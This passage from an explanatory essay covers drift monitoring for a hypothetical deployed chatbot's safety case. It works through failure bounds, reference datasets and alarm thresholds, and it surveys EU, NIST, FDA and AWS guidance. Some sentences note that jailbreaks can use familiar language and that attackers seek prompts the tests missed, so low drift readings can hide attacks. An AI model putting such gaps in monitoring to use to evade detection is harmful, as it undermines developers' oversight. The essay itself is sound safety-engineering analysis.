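Suppose users gradually discover the chatbot's tools, and agent tasks rise from 1.9% to 12.9% of traffic. Everyday questions fall to 50% and coding to 29%, while health and misuse keep their shares. The total variation distance from launch traffic is now

½ × (10 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 11) = 11 percentage points, or 0.110.

The distance from the evaluation set was 0.500 at launch and is now 0.499:

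- at launch, ½ × (40 + 10 + 22 + 27.9 + 0.1) = 50.0 points
- now, ½ × (30 + 9 + 22 + 27.9 + 10.9) = 49.9 points

The distance from the tests falls slightly because everyday questions and coding have moved 11 points closer to their shares of the tests, while agent tasks have moved 10.8 points away. The distance from the red-team set stays at 0.869 because the gains and losses relative to that set cancel exactly. The distance from the post-training data falls from 0.150 to 0.129, mainly because everyday questions are now closer to their 45% share of that data.

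For the failure bound, the formula from Bishop and Povyakalo divides each class's share of use by its number of tests and multiplies the largest result by about 3. At launch the largest result came from everyday questions, which had 1,000 tests. It now comes from agent tasks, which had 100:

- at launch, 3 × 0.60 / 1,000 = 0.18%
- now, 3 × 0.129 / 100 = 0.39%

The bound has more than doubled, but only the distance from launch traffic has increased. A developer monitoring the distance from any of the other three references would have seen no cause for concern.

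Even the distance from launch traffic doesn't measure the damage. If health questions had gained those 11 points instead, all from everyday questions, the distance would still be 0.110. But the developer has 1,500 health tests, so the bound would fall to 0.15%. So after an alarm, the developer has to check which class grew and how many tests it has.

### Misuse grows

Now suppose that agent tasks stay at their launch level, misuse rises from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, and everyday questions fall by the same 0.9 percentage points.

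| | At launch | Agent tasks grow | Misuse grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from launch traffic | 0 | 0.110 | 0.009 |
| Distance from evaluation set | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.491 |
| Distance from red-team set | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.860 |
| Distance from post-training data | 0.150 | 0.129 | 0.141 |
| 95% failure bound | 0.18% | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| Misuse attempts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

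Misuse attempts have grown tenfold, but the distance from launch traffic is only 0.009. With 1,000 prompts from each period, chance alone typically produces a measured distance of about 0.025, so a test of the overall mix would probably miss the change. Counting misuse attempts directly would easily reveal it, because their expected number in 10,000 prompts rises from ten to 100.

The failure bound hardly moves either, since everyday questions still determine it. The increase appears only in a separate bound for misuse. The 1,400 clean misuse tests limit the failure rate on such prompts to about 0.21%. That allows about two harmful answers per million prompts at launch and 21 after the change. Both numbers are small next to the 1,800 failures per million that the overall bound allows, but a developer who fears misuse most would care about the increase. The real number could also be higher,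 because attackers look for prompts that the tests missed.

*DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on software that filters toxic comments, criticises existing drift monitors for often treating drift as a single global property of the inputs or predictions. The misuse example supports that criticism. DriftGuard's design combines a global measure with separate signals for harmful content and for risk in the model.

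An alarm caused by harmful prompts doesn't necessarily mean that a safety classifier has become less accurate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a monitor for classifiers that screen a language model's inputs, using a benign reference and shifted data that consists mostly of harmful prompts. The paper acknowledges that an alarm can reflect the mix of harmful and harmless prompts as well as changes in wording, and that its benchmark doesn't measure whether the classifier has lost accuracy.

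### Matching references to claims

A standard frequency test would raise an alarm every day against three of the four references, so each reference needs its own kind of alarm. For launch traffic, an alarm should mean that class shares have changed. For the evaluation set and the post-training data, it should mean that more prompts lack a near match in the reference. For the red-team set, it should mean that more prompts resemble known attacks. The table assumes that the developer has graded a sample of the launch replies.

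| Reference | Rate claim | Coverage claim | Robustness claim | Generalisation claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch traffic | Alarm: recompute the bound. Silence: the graded rate probably still applies to the same model. | Alarm: check whether the growing use has tests. Silence: no large new use, though small ones may exist. | Alarm: usually a change among ordinary users. Silence: almost no evidence, because attacks are rare. | Alarm: grade replies to the growing use. Silence: the graded behaviour still describes common uses. |
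| Evaluation set | Alarm: part of use has no measured failure rate. Silence: test results are usable once weighted by use. | Alarm: direct evidence of an untested use. Silence: most prompts have a test nearby, perhaps only one. | Alarm: a new attack or a harmless new topic. Silence: weak evidence, because an attack can resemble a passed test. | Alarm: nobody has measured behaviour on these prompts. Silence: supports the claim if the tests differ from the training data. |
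| Red-team set | Alarm: recompute the rate with the larger share of attacks. Silence: known attacks have not become much more common. | Alarm: more of a use that the red team has already tried. Silence: no evidence about other uses. | Alarm: more attempts, so search harder for weaknesses. Silence: fewer attacks, or attacks of a new kind. | Alarm: check that trained refusals hold against these users. Silence: no evidence. |
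| Post-training data | Alarm or silence: no failure rate to carry over. | Alarm: a reason to write new tests. Silence: training on a use is not a test of it. | Alarm: possibly an attack in an unfamiliar style. Silence: weak evidence, because jailbreaks can use familiar language. | Alarm: the claim now matters more, so test these prompts. Silence: the claim matters less, but the model may still misbehave. |

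Launch traffic is the best reference for a rate claim, because it has the right frequencies and the developer can grade the replies. The evaluation set is the best reference for a coverage claim. These references aren't interchangeable. In the example, 100 agent tests might be enough to give most new agent prompts a near match, so a detector suited to the coverage claim could raise no alarm while the failure bound doubled.

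Post-training data helps decide where to test a generalisation claim, but the test results have to determine whether the claim holds. None of the four references suits a robustness claim well, since a low count of known attacks is weak evidence of robustness.

### One reference or several

A developer who makes all four kinds of claim therefore has a good reason to keep several references. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, similarly recommends testing updates on both a persistent set of old cases and a fresh set drawn from shifted conditions. The old cases show whether an update has changed earlier behaviour, and the fresh ones show how the new version handles changed use.

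More references mean more false alarms. With four daily detectors at the 5% level, at least one would raise a false alarm on about 68 days a year if their errors were independent, compared with about 18 for a single detector. The real number would probably be lower, because all four would run on the same sample of traffic. Lowering each detector's rate to 1.25% would keep the combined rate at or below 5%, but each detector would then miss more real changes.

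With several references, a developer can also pick the most reassuring one afterwards. After the growth in agent tasks, the hypothetical developer could truthfully report that traffic had moved closer to the post-training data and no further from either set of tests, even though the failure bound had doubled.

To address a similar problem in red teaming, Kaur proposes that developers publicly register the harm categories, the failure rates they aim to detect, their sampling strategy and their decision criteria before deciding on a release. Developers could likewise register in advance which reference and threshold they will use for each safety claim. Drift measured against other references could still prompt an investigation, but a low reading on one of them could not override an alarm from the registered reference.

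Registration doesn't prevent a developer from naming an insensitive reference. A reviewer could guard against this by asking for the detector's result on planted changes, such as the two in the example. If the detector misses them, its threshold is too high or the reference is wrong. The reviewer could also ask for its result when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which concerns changes in a model's behaviour, includes a "null test" that compares two independent samples from the same model to measure how much apparent drift is noise. For traffic, the developer could compare two random samples from the launch month. If the detector often raises an alarm on that comparison, its threshold is too low.

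### What a safety case should record

Zhao's invented claim about a customer-support model is a good template because the developer can calculate how much use can change before the claim no longer holds. If the tests match use, 119 independent conversations without a severe failure are enough to bound the severe failure rate at the required 2.5%. With 200 such conversations, the bound is about 1.5%, so the claim holds as long as no kind of billing dispute is more than about 1.67 times as common in use as in the tests.

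The same calculation gives alarm thresholds for the invented chatbot. Suppose its developer claims, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.2% of replies are harmful. Rearranging the formula for the bound gives

largest allowed share of a class = 0.002 × number of tests / 3.

Everyday questions and coding may each reach 67% of traffic, because each has 1,000 tests, but agent tasks may reach only 6.7%. If the developer had set these limits at launch, the alarm would have sounded when agent tasks were about halfway to 12.9%. The threshold follows from the safety claim, whereas a conventional 0.05 significance level depends only on how often the developer will tolerate false alarms.

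For misuse the formula allows a share of 93%, which is no use as a limit. The developer needs a separate one, chosen according to how many attempts its safeguards and staff can handle. A complete record might look like this:

| Entry | The invented chatbot |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 95% confidence, at most 0.2% of replies are harmful |
| Reference | A random sample of 100,000 launch prompts, sorted into five classes |
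| Date | The first month after release |
| Source of traffic | The consumer app, from users who permit the use of their data; no business accounts or traffic from other companies' programs |
| Evidence | No failures in 5,000 evaluation prompts, with the number of tests in each class |
| Threshold | Everyday questions or coding above 67%, agent tasks above 6.7%, misuse above 0.2% |
| Response to an alarm | Grade a sample of the growing class and recompute the bound within two weeks |
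| Rule for replacement | A new reference requires new safety evidence |

The shares are estimates, so the developer should leave a margin below each limit for sampling error. This record's source entry also limits the claim to the consumer app, so the developer would need another record for business customers.

The evidence entry has to state what counts as one trial. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2's model card, where Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful answer, at between 0.33% and 3.09%, but not the share of answers that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience. In nine public documents from leading developers,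 Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

Zhao would also record the version of everything that affects the result, including the service's model, standing instructions, retrievable documents, filters and permissions. The scoring rules and the judge need version numbers too, because a stricter judge can raise the measured failure rate even if the service hasn't changed. Zhao wants the operational profile to include a date, uncertainty estimates, a list of gaps and the changes that would trigger an update, and would check whether the profile helps predict outcomes in later use. A developer could check a reference the same way, by using it to forecast next month's failures.

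Such a record is useful only if the developer keeps consulting it. Feakins and colleagues cite an older complaint among safety engineers about "shelf-ware", safety cases that nobody uses after approval. A developer can keep a case in use without repeating every test for every release. Zhao suggests combining light monitoring with periodic updates and running a fuller set of tests after material changes.

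### When to replace the reference

After agent tasks have grown to 12.9%, the invented developer's alarm sounds every day. Adopting the latest month as the reference would reset the distance from the reference to zero and stop any alarm based on it. But the tests would be the same, and the failure bound would still be 0.39%, about twice the claimed limit of 0.2%. Repeatedly replacing the reference would also hide slow growth, as a rolling reference does.

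The developer therefore needs new safety evidence before the new reference can support the old claim. The developer could run more agent tests. If 94 more produce no failures, the total of 194 brings the bound just below 0.2%. This leaves almost no room for the agent share of traffic to grow, so a developer who expects it to reach 20% would need 300 agent tests in total. Alternatively, the developer could grade a random sample of replies from the new month. If 5,000 independent replies contained no failures, the bound would be 0.06%, because the evidence would have the same mix as the traffic. This takes far more work than running 94 tests, but it also captures changes within each class.

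If the developer can do neither, it can keep its old evidence and weaken the claim from 0.2% to 0.4%. It may also keep a rolling reference of recent traffic for forecasting or finding software faults, as long as the safety case doesn't rely on it.

A bound on the overall failure rate may not be enough if the use that is growing is particularly dangerous. With 194 clean tests, agent tasks could still fail about 1.5% of the time. Kaur derives the amount of evidence needed from how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose the developer considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and thinks agent tasks are equally likely to fail once in 100 or once in 200. It would need evidence that multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 100, which takes 915 clean tests. The 194 tests multiply the odds by only about 2.7.

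A new model also requires new evidence, even if the reference stays the same. *RADE* proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes behaviour,

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g is the type of outcome that a version of the system chooses for a request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. In practice, the developer estimates this probability by running both versions on the persistent set. If 50 of 5,000 requests get a different type of outcome, D is 1%, and those 50 are the ones to inspect. Some of the changes may be improvements. The measure misses an answer that becomes more dangerous but remains an answer, so *RADE* recommends scoring the content as well. D also depends on the mix of requests in the set, so the safety case should record that mix.

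### Baselines in official texts

A drift detector could help AI developers meet several provisions of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers of the most capable models can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory must report the model's past and expected use to the EU's AI Office, along with its assumptions about that use. The signatory must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined, and the code lists a material change in the model's use as an example of such grounds.

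These duties cover much of the record described above, but neither the measure on monitoring after release nor the measure on updates specifies a set of inputs to compare against, or how large a change in use must be to count as material. The chapter uses the term "safe reference model", but for an existing model with which a developer compares the risks of another one. Logging and analysing inputs and outputs in a way that protects privacy is one of eleven example methods for monitoring.

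The reports also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples show what the tests look like but are far too few to estimate the share of each class. The AI Office can ask for more, which would let it compare the tests with the reported use. The European Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

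The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has identified baselines as an unsolved problem. Its report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists "Establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as a gap in current practice, and the detection of drift as a barrier. Workshop participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or correction once an organisation had set its baseline. One participant found it unclear what organisations plan to do when they detect an anomaly, which is a good reason to include the response in a safety case. The report surveys problems and doesn't aim to prescribe a baseline.

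HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes January 2025 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), under which manufacturers of medical devices that use AI should generally have a plan to identify and respond to changes in performance after a device goes on sale. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* reports that earlier draft guidance set out what manufacturers' evaluation protocols should contain, including suitable metrics and performance targets that a revised algorithm must meet.

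In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on practical ways to measure how AI medical devices perform in real use. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) reports that the request covered methods for detecting changes in both input and output. According to *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025), the agency thinks fixed benchmarks and tests on past data can help establish a baseline understanding of a device's performance, but aren't designed to predict its behaviour in changing conditions. This baseline is a level of performance, whereas a drift detector needs a set of inputs with their frequencies.

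AWS's more specific guidance, *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, recommends collecting baseline metrics during normal operation, including busy and quiet periods and seasonal variation, and comparing live data with them. This baseline is close to an early-deployment reference, so the developer would still have to grade a sample of the outputs before using it in a safety case.
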